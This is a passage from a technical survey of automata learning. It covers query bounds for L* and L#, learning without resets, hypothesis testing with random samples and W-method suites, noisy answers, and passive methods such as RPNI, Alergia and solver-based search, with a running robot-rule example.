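| Rivest and Schapire | n(kn + 1) + (n − 1)⌈log₂ m⌉ | 101,090 |
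| TTT | proportional to kn² + n log m | about 101,000 |
| L# | (k + 1)n(n + 1) + (n + 1)⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 | 112,111 |

The figure for TTT assumes a constant factor of 1. The formula for L#, which Wissmann proved in Agda, includes equivalence queries. The last three algorithms have the same growth rate, so the small differences between them mean little. Nearly all the improvement over L* comes from replacing m with its logarithm.

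No algorithm can do much better on every system. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, consider transducers in which half of the states have k − 1 transitions with unknown targets. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are 450 such transitions, each with 50 possible targets. In the worst case the learner has to try 49 of them, one output query at a time, or use an equivalence query, which reveals at most one target. If M is the number of output queries and E the number of wrong hypotheses, then for every learner some system requires

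M + (⌈n/2⌉ − 1) · E ≥ (k − 1) · ⌊n/2⌋ · (⌈n/2⌉ − 1).

Here the right-hand side is 22,050. An earlier bound by Balcázar and colleagues, (k − 1)n²/16, gives only 5,625. A learner that proposes 99 wrong hypotheses still needs 17,199 output queries, so Rivest and Schapire's limit is within a factor of six of the best possible.

It is still unknown whether every learner needs the n log m term. Kruger and colleagues prove that L# does, using a teacher that pads counterexamples with inputs that change nothing. They also show that L# sometimes needs n − 1 equivalence queries. In their example, each state has its own input that identifies it, and L# does not try that input in the right place until a counterexample contains it. They do not know whether choosing inputs adaptively changes the lower bounds.

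*The query complexity of learning DFA* (Balcázar, Díaz and colleagues, 1994) shows that randomized learners still need many membership queries. It also proves that a learner can make fewer equivalence queries by asking more membership queries. Balcázar proved that even with polynomially many processors, learning a DFA takes time close to linear in its number of states.

Real systems are usually much easier than these worst cases. Vaandrager and colleagues tested L# on models of bank cards and of the network protocols SSH, TCP and TLS, the largest with 66 states and 13 inputs. L# needed between kn and 4kn output queries. For the largest model this range is 858 to 3,432, while kn² is 56,628. One reason is that the states of real systems are often easy to tell apart. Kruger and colleagues found that in 23 of 46 such models, a single input is enough to tell any two states apart, and in more than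 two thirds, a sequence of at most two inputs is enough.

A learner built on this tries every sequence of three inputs from each known state and asks no equivalence queries. Its result is correct if sequences of two inputs can tell all the states apart, which the user has to know or assume. On 32 of 33 models, it needed fewer queries than L# combined with a program that tests hypotheses. For the SSH server Dropbear, whose model has 17 states and 13 inputs, it took 35,254 queries, compared with 114,081 for L# and the testing program.

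The plain table can still be competitive. If counterexamples are short, as with wr, binary search saves little. A table also applies each new continuation to every history, which can reveal further states without another equivalence query. This helps when checking a hypothesis is slow. In experiments by Vaandrager and colleagues, the table with Rivest and Schapire's search sent the most symbols during learning. When they also counted the symbols used to test hypotheses, all the algorithms had similar totals, because testing took most of the effort.

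Memory can also limit L#. Its first implementation could not learn a printer controller with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, because the observation tree would have needed about 25 million nodes. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) adapts L# to the related problem of looking for the smallest separating automaton. Such an automaton must accept one set of words and reject another, but it may do either with the remaining words.

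### Using what is already known

The lower bounds apply to learners that know only the alphabet and perhaps the number of states. Fica and Otop let a person advise the learner with rewrite rules. A rule such as ww → w means that replacing ww with w anywhere in a history never changes whether the history is allowed. The learner shortens each history with the rules before asking about it, and reuses the answer if it already has one for the shortened history.

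For the wet robot, a person could give the rules ww → w, dd → d and rr → r, since immediately repeating an event has no further effect. The learner can then skip ww, rr, wwr, wrr and wrrr, which reduces the membership queries from 17 to 12. Wrong advice can make the correct automaton impossible to learn. For example, the rule rd → dr would mean that the order of recharging and drying off does not matter, so the learner would give wrd and wdr the same answer, although only wdr is allowed.

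Advice can also replace equivalence queries. Before submitting a hypothesis, the learner checks that, from every state, both sides of each rule lead to the same state. If they do not, it can construct two words that should have the same answer but get different ones from the hypothesis. One membership query then shows which word is a counterexample.

The reduction in queries depends on the advice. Fica and Otop generated 100 random DFAs with 500 to 1,000 states in which repeating one particular letter had no effect. The corresponding rule reduced equivalence queries by 15% on average and membership queries by 5%, but membership queries rose in 16 cases, by up to 9%. They explain that some counterexamples are more informative than others, and that advice changes which ones the learner sees.

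Advice helped much more with systems made of two independent components, where the rules state that events in different components can swap places. For one such system with 255 states, membership queries fell from 400,319 to 177,084 and equivalence queries from 153 to 6. The person giving this advice must know which events belong to which component, but other algorithms discover the components during learning.

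Knowledge about errors can save even more. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger and colleagues (2026) gave a version of L# a complete and correct description of which input sequences avoid errors. It used an average of 8,368 input symbols, including tests, to learn a 115-state model of industrial software from ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. Ordinary L# had found only 27 states when it passed the budget of one million symbols, and a version that recognised error outputs but lacked the description reached 73. The researchers extracted the description from a model they already had, so the result shows the benefit of perfect knowledge. An older version of the same system is a more common source of knowledge. *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) adapts L# to use models of such similar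 systems.

A large alphabet also causes unnecessary queries. Suppose the robot's policy reads the battery level as a whole number from 0 to 100 and sends the robot to the charger when the level is below 20. An ordinary learner treats the readings as 101 separate symbols and tests each one in every state. A symbolic automaton instead labels its transitions with predicates, which are conditions on the input such as "below 20". *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) gives an algorithm for learning transducers of this kind, even when the alphabet is infinite.

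Their learner keeps a small set of example inputs and generalises from them. For the battery, it might start with level 0 and assume that the robot goes to the charger at every level. If the teacher returns 60 as a counterexample, the learner can put the boundary at 60, and later counterexamples move it down to 20. The inputs 0 and 20 are then enough to describe the rule, and Irie and colleagues call such inputs essential. They prove that the number of equivalence queries grows at most linearly with the number of states, whereas the earlier analysis for symbolic DFAs gave a quadratic upper bound. They also prove the first lower bound for learning symbolic automata, which is close to their upper bound. In their experiments, the learner needed far fewer queries than the upper bound because it usually found new states and new essential inputs at the same time.

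### Learning without a reset

All the methods so far start each query from the initial state. A running robot or a deployed server often cannot be restarted thousands of times, so Rivest and Schapire's 1989 paper replaces the reset with a homing sequence. This is a fixed input sequence whose outputs show which state the machine has reached at the end, so any two starting states that produce the same outputs also lead to the same final state. In the robot's policy, b alone is a homing sequence. After b, the robot is in state dry if it went to the charger and in state wet if it went to the mat.

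Every finite automaton has a homing sequence. Easwaran gives a simple way to construct one when the automaton is known. The construction starts with the empty sequence. As long as two starting states produce the same outputs on the sequence but lead to different end states, it appends a sequence that separates those end states. This takes at most n − 1 rounds, each adding at most n − 1 symbols, so the result has at most (n − 1)² symbols.

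A homing sequence h identifies the current state but does not return the machine to a chosen one. The learner therefore runs a separate copy of L* for each possible output of h. In each round it executes h and then carries out the next query of the copy that matches the output. The robot's policy needs two copies, one that always starts from dry and one from wet. The first copy to finish has learned the whole policy.

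This takes more work than learning with a reset. If one copy needs N_M membership queries and proposes N_E wrong hypotheses, the learner may need n(N_M + N_E) rounds, because it can end up dividing its queries among n copies. With 100 states, 10 inputs and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, the upper bound rises from about 101,000 membership queries to 10.1 million rounds, each of which begins with the homing sequence.

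Usually the learner is not given a homing sequence, so it starts with a guess and treats it as correct. If the guess is wrong, one copy of L* may receive answers from two different states, and the same query can produce two different outputs. When this happens, the learner appends that query to its homing sequence and starts again. Rivest and Schapire prove that this method finds the correct automaton with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in the size of the automaton, the length of the longest counterexample and log(1/δ).

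Other methods also reduce the need for a teacher. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* treats automata in which a random walk soon visits every state. Its learner starts with such a walk and needs no equivalence queries. When there is no reset, it uses a homing sequence. The hW-inference algorithm of Groz and colleagues (2020) learns from one long, uninterrupted run and a few equivalence queries. Vaandrager and colleagues report that it is competitive with a descendant of L*, but that its performance can vary greatly between models of similar size and structure.

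Learning without a reset generally requires every state to be reachable from every other state. The robot's policy meets this condition, because w leads from dry to wet and d leads back. The DFA for the wet-robot rule does not, because no event leads out of the violated state. Once the robot has recharged while wet, every later answer is no, and the learner cannot return to dry or wet to finish its tests.

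## Checking a hypothesis when nobody knows the answer

L* needs a teacher who can tell whether a hypothesis is right, but a bank card or a printer only responds to inputs. In practice, the learner replaces each equivalence query with tests, running a set of words on the system and comparing its responses with those of the hypothesis. Any word on which they differ is a counterexample. If no test shows a difference, either the hypothesis is right or the tests missed every word on which it is wrong.

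Checking a hypothesis can take many tests, as a combination lock shows. Suppose a lock opens only on one six-digit code. A DFA with eight states describes it: seven count the correct digits so far, from none to six, and one represents any attempt with a wrong digit. The learner's first queries all get the answer no, so its first hypothesis is a lock that never opens. If a teacher returns the code as a counterexample, and later counterexamples are no longer than eight digits, Rivest and Schapire's method needs at most 669 membership queries to find all eight states. Without a teacher, the learner can only try codes, and in the worst case it has to try all one million. At five seconds per attempt, this takes 58 days.

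A code of n symbols is like the language with a single 20-symbol word. Its automaton needs only n + 2 states, but finding the code can take up to kⁿ attempts, where k is the size of the alphabet. Angluin proved in 1988 that the search stays exponential even if the learner can also ask whether the unknown language contains everything that a proposed automaton accepts.

### Random samples

The simplest test is to draw words at random and accept the hypothesis if enough of them agree with it. Angluin calculated how many are enough. The tester chooses a probability distribution over words, and the error of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the system on a word drawn from this distribution. The user sets the largest acceptable error, e, and the acceptable probability, d, that the learner stops with a hypothesis whose error exceeds e.

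If a hypothesis has an error of at least e, a random word agrees with it with probability at most 1 − e. The probability that m independent words all agree is therefore at most

(1 − e)ᵐ ≤ exp(−em).

The learner may check many hypotheses, and each check is another chance to accept a bad one. Angluin therefore allows a failure probability of d/2 at the first check, d/4 at the second and d/2ⁱ at the i-th. However many checks there are, these add up to at most d. The i-th check needs enough words to make exp(−em) no larger than d/2ⁱ, which gives

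m ≥ (1/e)(ln(1/d) + i ln 2).

For e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the first check needs 369 words and the tenth 993. A system with ten states needs at most ten checks, or 6,813 words in total. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) adds up the same series and finds that the total grows with the square of the number of checks. Increasing confidence by reducing d to 0.0005 adds only about 461 words to each check, but increasing accuracy by reducing e to 0.0001 raises the first check from 369 words to 36,889.

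The guarantee holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. The wet robot's first hypothesis allows every history. If the tester makes each word from ten random events, with w, d and r equally likely, 70% of the words break the rule, and the first few samples will almost certainly expose the error. If the tester instead samples from the robot's daily work, where it recharges while wet in only one run in 1,000, the hypothesis has a 69% chance of passing all 369 tests. It also satisfies the guarantee, because its error is 0.001. After a flood, when the robot may recharge while wet more often, the same hypothesis could be wrong every day.

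Similarly, the hypothesis that the lock never opens is wrong on only one of the million six-digit codes, so testing random codes will almost never refute it. But the lock's owner, who enters the correct code every day, would find the hypothesis wrong every time.

The tester must also choose how long the words are, because no distribution gives equal probability to all words of every length. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) add a random symbol with probability 0.99 and stop with probability 0.01 at each step, which gives an average length of 99 symbols.

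### Test suites with a limit on hidden states

Systematic tests can guarantee that the hypothesis is correct for all words, but only if the tester assumes a limit on the system's number of states. Kruger and colleagues point out that for any finite set of tests, some machine passes them all and still differs from the hypothesis. One example is a lock whose code is longer than every test.

The best-known method is the W-method, which *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) credits to Chow and Vasilevskii. It assumes that the system has at most x states more than the hypothesis. Every test joins three parts:

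- an access word, which leads to one of the hypothesis's n states;
- a middle part, which can be any sequence of up to x + 1 inputs;
- a sequence from a set W, chosen so that any two states of the hypothesis give different outputs on at least one sequence in W.

The first case is a system with no extra states. The tests without a middle part run W after each access word. If the outputs match, the system has at least n different states, and by assumption it has no others. The tests with one middle symbol then follow each transition and run W after it, which checks both its output and the state it leads to.

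If there are x extra states, each can be reached from one of the n known states with at most x inputs, because allowing one more input always reaches at least one new state until none are left. The middle part therefore needs up to x inputs to reach an extra state and one more to test its transitions.

For the robot's two-state policy, the access words are ε and w. W contains only b, because a low battery sends a dry robot to the charger and a wet one to the drying mat. With no extra states, the suite has five tests: bb, db, wbb, wdb and wwb. The shorter combinations are prefixes of these, so they need no separate runs.

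Now suppose the real controller wrongly sends a wet robot to the charger when it reports a low battery for the third time in a row. Counting the reports takes two extra states. All five tests pass, because none contains three reports in a row. The suite for one extra state has 15 tests, including wbbb, which exposes this fault. Each extra state multiplies the number of tests by the number of inputs, here three, so guaranteeing that the suite catches every fault takes 45 tests for two extra states and 295,245 for ten.

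Vaandrager's 2017 review *Model Learning* gives the general worst case: if the hypothesis has n states and the system has n′, the tests must contain all k^(n′−n) sequences of n′ − n inputs. For the lock, the first hypothesis has one state and the system has eight, so the tests must contain 10⁷ sequences. This is more than the million possible codes because an eight-state lock could also have a seven-digit code if each wrong digit sent it back to the start.

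*CacheQuery* (2019), which learns how processors choose which data to remove from their caches, proves that if a hypothesis passes the test suite, either it is right or the system has more states than the tester assumed. The tester usually cannot check which is true. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) describes a fixed limit on extra states as common practice.

Later methods mostly shorten the last part of the test. The Wp-method, for example, runs all of W only to confirm the states. After the remaining transitions, it runs just the sequences that identify the expected state. This can save many tests, but *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) notes that no newer method improves on the W-method's worst case, which is already optimal. Randomised versions draw the middle part from all possible sequences, so they can find faults behind many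 hidden states, but a finite number of draws no longer guarantees finding them.

Known requirements can also reveal errors before testing starts. In black-box checking, which Peled and colleagues introduced, a program first checks the hypothesis against the requirements. It might find a word after which the hypothesis lets a wet robot recharge. The tester then runs this word on the robot. If the robot does recharge while wet, the tester has found a fault. Otherwise the word is a counterexample to the hypothesis, and the learner continues.

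### Costs on real systems

Learning a small system can take few queries. Aarts and colleagues learned models of bank and credit cards from several European countries. According to Vaandrager's review, each card took between 855 and 1,696 queries, including tests, and its model had four to eight states. The models revealed no security flaws. Chalupar and colleagues built a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking. Their four-state model of one version revealed a security flaw, and a three-state model of the new version showed that the manufacturer had removed it.

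De Ruiter and Poll tested nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and found new security flaws in three. In the model of Java's implementation, two paths led to the exchange of application data, only one of them a normal run of the protocol. An attacker could use the other to read and alter data while both sides believed the connection was secure. A tester can confirm such a flaw by running the path on the real software, even if the test suite is incomplete. A model that shows no flaw is weaker evidence, because the tests may have missed a state.

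The TLS models have only 6 to 16 states because De Ruiter and Poll put a mapper between the learner and the software. The mapper turns each abstract symbol into a full network message and translates the reply back. This keeps the alphabet small, but the model lacks anything the mapper leaves out. Another way to reduce the work is to learn a model for a few inputs first and use it to find counterexamples when more inputs are added.

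The largest measured case is the printer controller with 3,410 states, used in Océ printers and copiers, that was too large for the first implementation of L#. Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015) count 77 inputs for it in *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, while its public benchmark entry, *Engine State Manager of Oce Printer*, lists 78 inputs and 265,980 transitions. They learned it with about 60 million queries. At one query per second, that many would take almost two years, so this approach is practical only for software that responds much faster.

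Smeenk and colleagues had more trouble testing hypotheses than building them. For some wrong hypotheses, none of the existing test methods they tried could find a counterexample. They then used an algorithm by Lee and Yannakakis that chooses each input after seeing the previous output, and added separating sequences for states the algorithm could not tell apart. This identified a state with three tests on average. At that rate, a test suite for the finished model would need about 790,000 tests if the controller is assumed to have no more states than the model, 61 million if it may have one more, and 4.7 billion if it may have two more. Smeenk and colleagues did not have to rely on such an assumption, because they also built a model directly from the controller's software and showed that the two models were equivalent.

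At Philips, Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager used a second system for comparison instead of a known model. They learned models of an old control component and its replacement, and a program compared the two models. When the models differed on a word, the engineers decided which response was wrong and changed that component. They found faults in both components. This method can miss faults that the components share, and differences that testing failed to reveal in either model.

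Because testing takes most of the effort, Kruger and colleagues also used their descriptions of errors to shorten the tests. Their 2026 benchmark covers existing models of 18 TLS implementations, 11 ASML components and 14 monitoring programs with up to 325 inputs, and they ran each experiment 30 times. After an error, these systems return only errors, so a test can stop at the first one. In a small TLS example, stopping there shortens the test suite from 18 input symbols to 11. With a complete description of the words that avoid errors, a single test of two symbols is enough.

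On the real TLS models, a learner that relied on a cautious description, written by hand from the published specification, always needed fewer symbols than one without it. When learners used descriptions only as hints, the benefit was usually small, whether the descriptions came from experts, recorded runs or ChatGPT.

Relying on a wrong description is risky because the learner skips the words that the description rules out. When Kruger and colleagues redirected four transitions in correct descriptions, 55.6% of the runs ended with a wrong model. With descriptions learned from 10,000 random traces, 87.1% did. The version that uses descriptions only as hints avoids this problem because it still tests those words.

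Large alphabets remain a barrier. In 2017, Vaandrager put the practical limit at about 100 inputs. In *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025), Henry, Mousavi and colleagues put it at a few hundred input and output symbols.

### Wrong answers

All of these methods assume that the system's answers are correct, and one wrong answer can damage a large part of the automaton. In the wet robot's run with 17 membership queries, suppose the test rig reports that wdr is forbidden, although the robot dried off before it recharged. The table row for wd then changes from 11 to 10, the same as the row for the wet state. The hypothesis still has three states, but d now leads from wet back to wet, so a robot that has been wet once is never allowed to recharge again. This DFA misclassifies 11,567 of the 59,049 possible histories of ten events, or about 20%.

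If errors occur independently each time, the learner can repeat each query and take the majority answer. With a 10% error rate, the chance that at least one of the 17 answers is wrong is 83%. Asking each query five times reduces this to 14%, and nine times to 1.5%, at a cost of 153 queries. For N queries with error rate p < ½, an odd number of repetitions t keeps the total probability of a wrong majority below d if

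t ≥ ln(N/d) / (2(½ − p)²).

For p = 0.1 and d = 0.05, this conservative formula gives 19 repetitions for 17 queries and 67 for the printer's 60 million. The number of repetitions grows slowly, but it applies to every query, so the printer would need about four billion queries in total. If the system behaves randomly, the majority answer gives only its most common response, and the learned automaton does not record the probabilities.

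When errors are rare, the learner can save effort by asking each query once and looking for contradictions. A robot that has broken the rule can never return to an allowed history, so if the rig reports wdr as forbidden but a later test reports wdrw as allowed, one of the answers must be wrong. The learner can repeat both queries, correct the stored answer and rebuild the states that depended on it. Without this check, it would treat wdrw as an ordinary counterexample and add states to explain the mistake. An error that never leads to a contradiction stays in the model.

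Repeating a question does not help if it always gets the same wrong answer. If the rig always rejects wdr but answers everything else correctly, the learner is learning a different language, which contains every allowed history except wdr. An exact learner would find the smallest DFA for this language, which has seven states instead of three because it must recognise that one word. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* discusses a related case in which the teacher does not know the answer, however often the learner asks. Some algorithms, such as the L# variant for separating automata, accept "don't know" as an answer.

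Ye and colleagues measured the effect of permanent errors on Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm, using random samples in place of equivalence queries. They generated 50 random DFAs and flipped each answer with a fixed probability, and repeating a query always gave the same answer. The table shows how often the learned DFA disagreed with the original.

| Answers flipped | Words on which the learned DFA was wrong |
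|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

The learned DFA was more accurate than the answers it was learned from when fewer than about 0.25% of those answers were flipped, and less accurate when more were. Replacing random symbols in the words instead of flipping answers produced a similar threshold.

Even at low error rates, the learner rarely stops when it reaches the correct DFA. Ye and colleagues set both e and d to 0.005. A correct DFA with 40 states would appear at about the fortieth check, which uses 6,605 words. If 0.1% of the answers are wrong, about seven of these words will seem to be counterexamples, and the correct DFA has about one chance in 740 of passing. The learner therefore keeps adding states to fit the errors. Ye and colleagues stopped it after 250 rounds, when the DFA had on average about twice as many states as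 the original. When the error rate was low, choosing a smaller DFA from an earlier round removed about a third of the states with little effect on accuracy.

Errors that follow a pattern were harder to remove. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues gave each symbol a number and made the system also accept every word whose sum was zero or less. When this changed the answers for 0.079% of words, the learned DFA was wrong on 0.108%, compared with 0.006% for random errors at a slightly higher rate. They suggest that this is because random errors have no structure to learn, whereas the learner treats a regular pattern as part of the system. A test rig that always times out on certain inputs would produce patterned errors, so its answers may be unsafe to learn from even if its error rate is low.

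## Learning from recorded traces alone

All the learners described so far can choose a word and run it on the system. But often only a log is available, because the robot no longer exists, experiments cost too much, or someone else made the recordings. A passive learner has to build its automaton from this log. Some logs do not contain enough information to determine the automaton, and even when they do, finding the automaton can take too long.

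### Successes without failures

In 1967 Gold studied a learner that reads an endless list of examples and may revise its hypothesis after each one. The learner identifies a language in the limit if, from some point on, its hypothesis is correct and never changes. *Learning Algorithms*, by Björklund, Björklund and Martens, describes the two kinds of list that Gold compared. A text lists only words that belong to the language. An informant lists every word over the alphabet and labels each one as belonging to the language or not.

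No learner can identify every regular language from text. Suppose a battery tolerates either at most n recharges, for some unknown n, or any number of them. The list repeats the histories ε and r until the learner guesses a limit of one, then adds rr until it guesses a limit of two, then rrr, and so on. If the learner never guesses some limit, it fails on a battery with that limit. If it guesses every limit, the list contains every possible number of recharges, so the battery has no limit, and the learner fails because it changes its hypothesis infinitely often.

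One failure would help a great deal, since a log that lists rrr as forbidden rules out every limit above two. With an informant, the learner can go through all DFAs in order of size and propose the first one that fits the examples so far. Each wrong DFA before the correct one eventually contradicts some example, so the learner reaches the correct one and keeps it. But the examples seen so far never prove that the current DFA is correct, because a later one could always contradict it.

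Gold's negative result applies to learners that must handle every regular language and every order of examples. Positive examples alone can be enough to learn a narrower class of languages. For instance, XML schemas use regular expressions to describe the permitted structure of data files. Björklund and colleagues report that the expressions in practical schemas usually have a restricted form that a program can learn from valid files alone.

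### Why small automata are hard to find

Trying every DFA in order of size is extremely slow, and a fast general method is unlikely to exist because Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA consistent with a log is NP-hard. The problem stays NP-hard even if the log is a single run over two symbols with a label after every step. If the log includes a label for every word up to a given length, a program can solve the problem in time polynomial in the size of the log, but the problem becomes NP-complete if even a small fixed fraction of those labels is missing.

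Finding a DFA only slightly larger than the smallest is also hard. Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial*, showed that if the smallest DFA consistent with a log has s states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one with fewer than s^c states, whatever the constant c, unless P = NP. This holds even with only two symbols, and even if the algorithm may return a regular expression instead. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, strengthened the result. For a log of size n, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a DFA within a factor of n^0.99 of the smallest size, or within any other power of n below 1. Copying the log into a tree always gives an automaton with about n states, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much better than that.

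These theorems concern small automata, but in 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that just predicting labels correctly can also be hard. Their learner sees random labelled words and may return any efficient program that predicts the labels of new words from the same source. A learner that succeeded for every DFA and every source could also be used to break cryptographic systems such as RSA. If these systems are secure, as is usually assumed, switching to a different representation, such as a neural network, does not avoid the problem. The obstacle is computing time, because a random log of polynomial size contains enough information to predict well.

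These results all concern the worst case. Angluin's learner avoids the difficulty by asking membership queries. A passive learner can avoid it if its log is favourable. For example, Björklund and colleagues cite a proof by Parekh and Honavar that DFAs can be learned in polynomial time when simple words are more likely than complicated ones.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Most practical methods start with a prefix tree, which has one node for every prefix of an allowed word in the log. The tree accepts exactly the allowed words it was built from, so it does not generalise. Merging two nodes makes it accept more. The best-known merging method is RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), which Oncina and García published in 1992. It works as follows:

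1. Make the root the first state.
2. Take the next node that is one symbol away from an existing state, shorter words first.
3. Try to merge this node with each existing state in turn. If a merged state then has two edges with the same symbol, merge the nodes they lead to as well.
4. Keep the first merge after which the machine still rejects every forbidden word in the log. If there is none, make the node a new state.
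5. Repeat from step 2 until no nodes are left.

Suppose the wet robot's log lists d, r, ww and wd as allowed and wr and wwr as forbidden. The prefix tree has six nodes: ε, w, d, r, ww and wd. RPNI treats them in this order:

| Node | Merge with ε | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| w | would accept wr | new state |
| d | no conflict | merged with ε |
| r | no conflict | merged with ε |
| ww | would accept wwr | merged with w |
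| wd | no conflict | merged with ε |

The two remaining states are dry and wet. Wet has no transition for r, so the machine rejects any history in which the robot recharges while wet. Adding a rejecting state for the missing transition gives the three-state DFA from the earlier sections.

These six words are a characteristic sample for RPNI and the wet-robot rule. A characteristic sample is a finite set of labelled words from which a particular learner obtains the correct automaton, even if any other correctly labelled words are added. The word wr is redundant, because wwr also prevents RPNI from merging w with ε, but the other five words are necessary. Without wwr, for example, RPNI would merge ww with ε, and the machine would treat a second soaking as if the robot had dried off.

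L* needed 17 membership queries to learn the same DFA, but it had no access to the rule, whereas someone who knew the rule picked these six words. A real log may lack some of them. The log in the first section listed r and wdr as allowed and wr as forbidden. RPNI learns a machine from that log that rejects d, because no allowed word begins with drying off.

RPNI runs in time polynomial in the size of the log, and every regular language has a characteristic sample for RPNI whose size is polynomial in the number of states. RPNI is guaranteed to find the smallest DFA only if the log contains such a sample, so this does not contradict the hardness results. Usually nobody can check whether the log contains one without knowing the correct DFA.

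The order of merges matters because one merge can rule out another. Evidence-driven state merging, a co-winner of the Abbadingo One competition for learning DFAs, therefore scores the possible merges and makes the highest-scoring one first. A merge scores higher if it brings more of the log's words together in the same states, since each of these words could have revealed a conflict.

### Using frequencies when there are no failures

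If a log contains no forbidden words, RPNI finds no conflicts and merges the whole tree into one state. Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, instead decides whether to merge two nodes by comparing how often each event follows them. It learns a probabilistic automaton from a prefix tree that also records how many runs pass through each node.

Suppose n₁ runs reach one node and f₁ of them continue with a recharge, while n₂ runs reach another node and f₂ of them continue with a recharge. Alergia treats the two frequencies as different if

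|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/c)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where c is an error level that the user chooses. It applies the same test to every other event and to the frequency with which runs end, and then to the nodes that follow. If it finds no difference, it merges the two nodes.

For example, the robot may recharge next in 120 of 400 runs when it is dry and in none of 100 when it is wet. With c = 0.05, the threshold is 0.20. The frequencies differ by 0.30, so Alergia keeps the states apart. With a quarter as many runs and the same frequencies, the threshold rises to 0.41. If the states also pass the other tests, Alergia merges them, and the automaton gives a wet robot a 24% chance of recharging next.

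Gold's theorem does not apply here because the runs are random samples, not a list in an arbitrary order. If the robot never recharges in 100 wet runs, that is stronger evidence about its behaviour than about the rule, since it might avoid recharging while wet out of habit even if the rule allowed it. Researchers have also used Alergia to model language-model agents, as a later section describes.

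### Exact search with a solver

When the smallest DFA matters more than speed, a program can search for it directly. Hosseinkhani and Leucker (2025), in *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning*, describe the usual method, which assigns each node of the prefix tree a number from 1 to k for the state it belongs to. The tree now includes the forbidden words as well. Two conditions must hold:

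- An allowed word and a forbidden word never get the same number.
- If two nodes have the same number, the nodes that follow them on the same symbol also have the same number.

The program translates these conditions into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, which looks for values that make it true. The program starts with k = 1 and increases k until the solver finds a solution. That solution gives a smallest DFA for the log, though there may be others of the same size.

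For the six words in the robot's log, the solver finds a DFA with two states. The initial state is rejecting, and every event leads from it to the accepting state. From the accepting state, r leads back to the initial state, while w and d leave the state unchanged. This DFA classifies all six words correctly but forbids dr, although a robot that has dried off may recharge. The six words are therefore not a characteristic sample for exact search. RPNI finds the correct rule from them partly because it always tries the initial state first.

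Hosseinkhani and Leucker replace the solver with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that scores each possible next state for every state and symbol, and raises the scores of choices that lead to correct classifications of the log. They report that it often outperformed RPNI on their benchmarks. The user has to fix the number of states in advance, and the learner may stop with an automaton that does not fit the whole log.

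### Running L* with blank cells

A log can also act as the teacher for L*. The learner looks up each membership query in the log, and checks a hypothesis by comparing it with every entry. If a word is not in the log, its cell stays blank. The robot's six words fill eight of the 14 cells in this table:

| | ε | r |
|---|---|---|
| **S:** ε | ? | 1 |
| w | ? | 0 |
| **S·Σ:** d | 1 | ? |
| r | 1 | ? |
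| ww | 1 | 0 |
| wd | 1 | ? |
| wr | 0 | ? |

The row for wd now fits both ε and w, although those two rows differ, so matching rows no longer identify a state. Drying off leads back to dry if wdr is allowed and has no effect if it is forbidden. Gold's 1978 algorithm used a similar table and returned the plain prefix tree if a cell it needed was blank. Later learners fill the blanks with guesses. If the solver sets ε to 0, for example, it can fill the other cells so that only two different rows remain, which again gives the wrong two-state DFA.

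The L# variant for separating automata, mentioned earlier, works with an incomplete teacher, which may answer "don't know". When its queries no longer help to tell states apart, a solver looks for a DFA with n states that agrees with every definite answer. If one exists, the learner submits it to the teacher. Otherwise, it increases n. The upper bound on its queries is exponential in the number of states, whereas L* with full answers needs only polynomially many.

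*An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* tests this learner on 1,900 logs from random DFAs with 4 to 23 states. Each log contains 20 random words of 30 symbols, with a label for every prefix. The learner solved 1,805 of them within 200 seconds each, compared with 1,073 for L*□, an earlier version of L* for incomplete teachers by Moeller and colleagues (2023). Heule and Verwer's solver-based program, which reads the whole log at once, solved every case with up to 21 states within the same time limit. Queries are therefore mainly useful for logs that are too large for a solver. Walinga and colleagues developed a learner for such logs that keeps the log in a database and retrieves only the words it needs.

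Blanks can also allow a smaller automaton. The same paper describes an online shop that crashes when a customer adds an item to the cart twice and then removes it. A DFA that accepts exactly the sequences leading to this crash needs 20 states, many of them only to track logins and logouts. If the teacher answers "don't know" for sequences that do not matter, the learner finds a much shorter description of the fault. For one ASML component, the new learner found a four-state description in 75 seconds, while an older method took more than five hours and returned nine states. In another case, the new learner returned six states and the older method four. The older method's random tests probably missed a counterexample, since the new learner looks for the smallest DFA.

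### A teacher that knows how answers are related

*Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) uses a teacher that can answer "don't know". This inductive teacher can also state that if one word belongs to the language, so does another, even if it does not know whether either belongs.

For the wet robot, a teacher may know that nothing can undo a breach of the rule, so every prefix of an allowed history is also allowed. Because r and ww are allowed, ε and w must be allowed too, and because wr is forbidden, wrr must also be forbidden. This fills three of the six blanks and rules out the two-state DFA. The rows for ε, w and wr are now 11, 10 and 00, as in the original run of L*. The words dr, rr and wdr are still blank, and each may be allowed or forbidden, so eight three-state DFAs remain possible. Adding these three words to the log would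 leave only the correct one.

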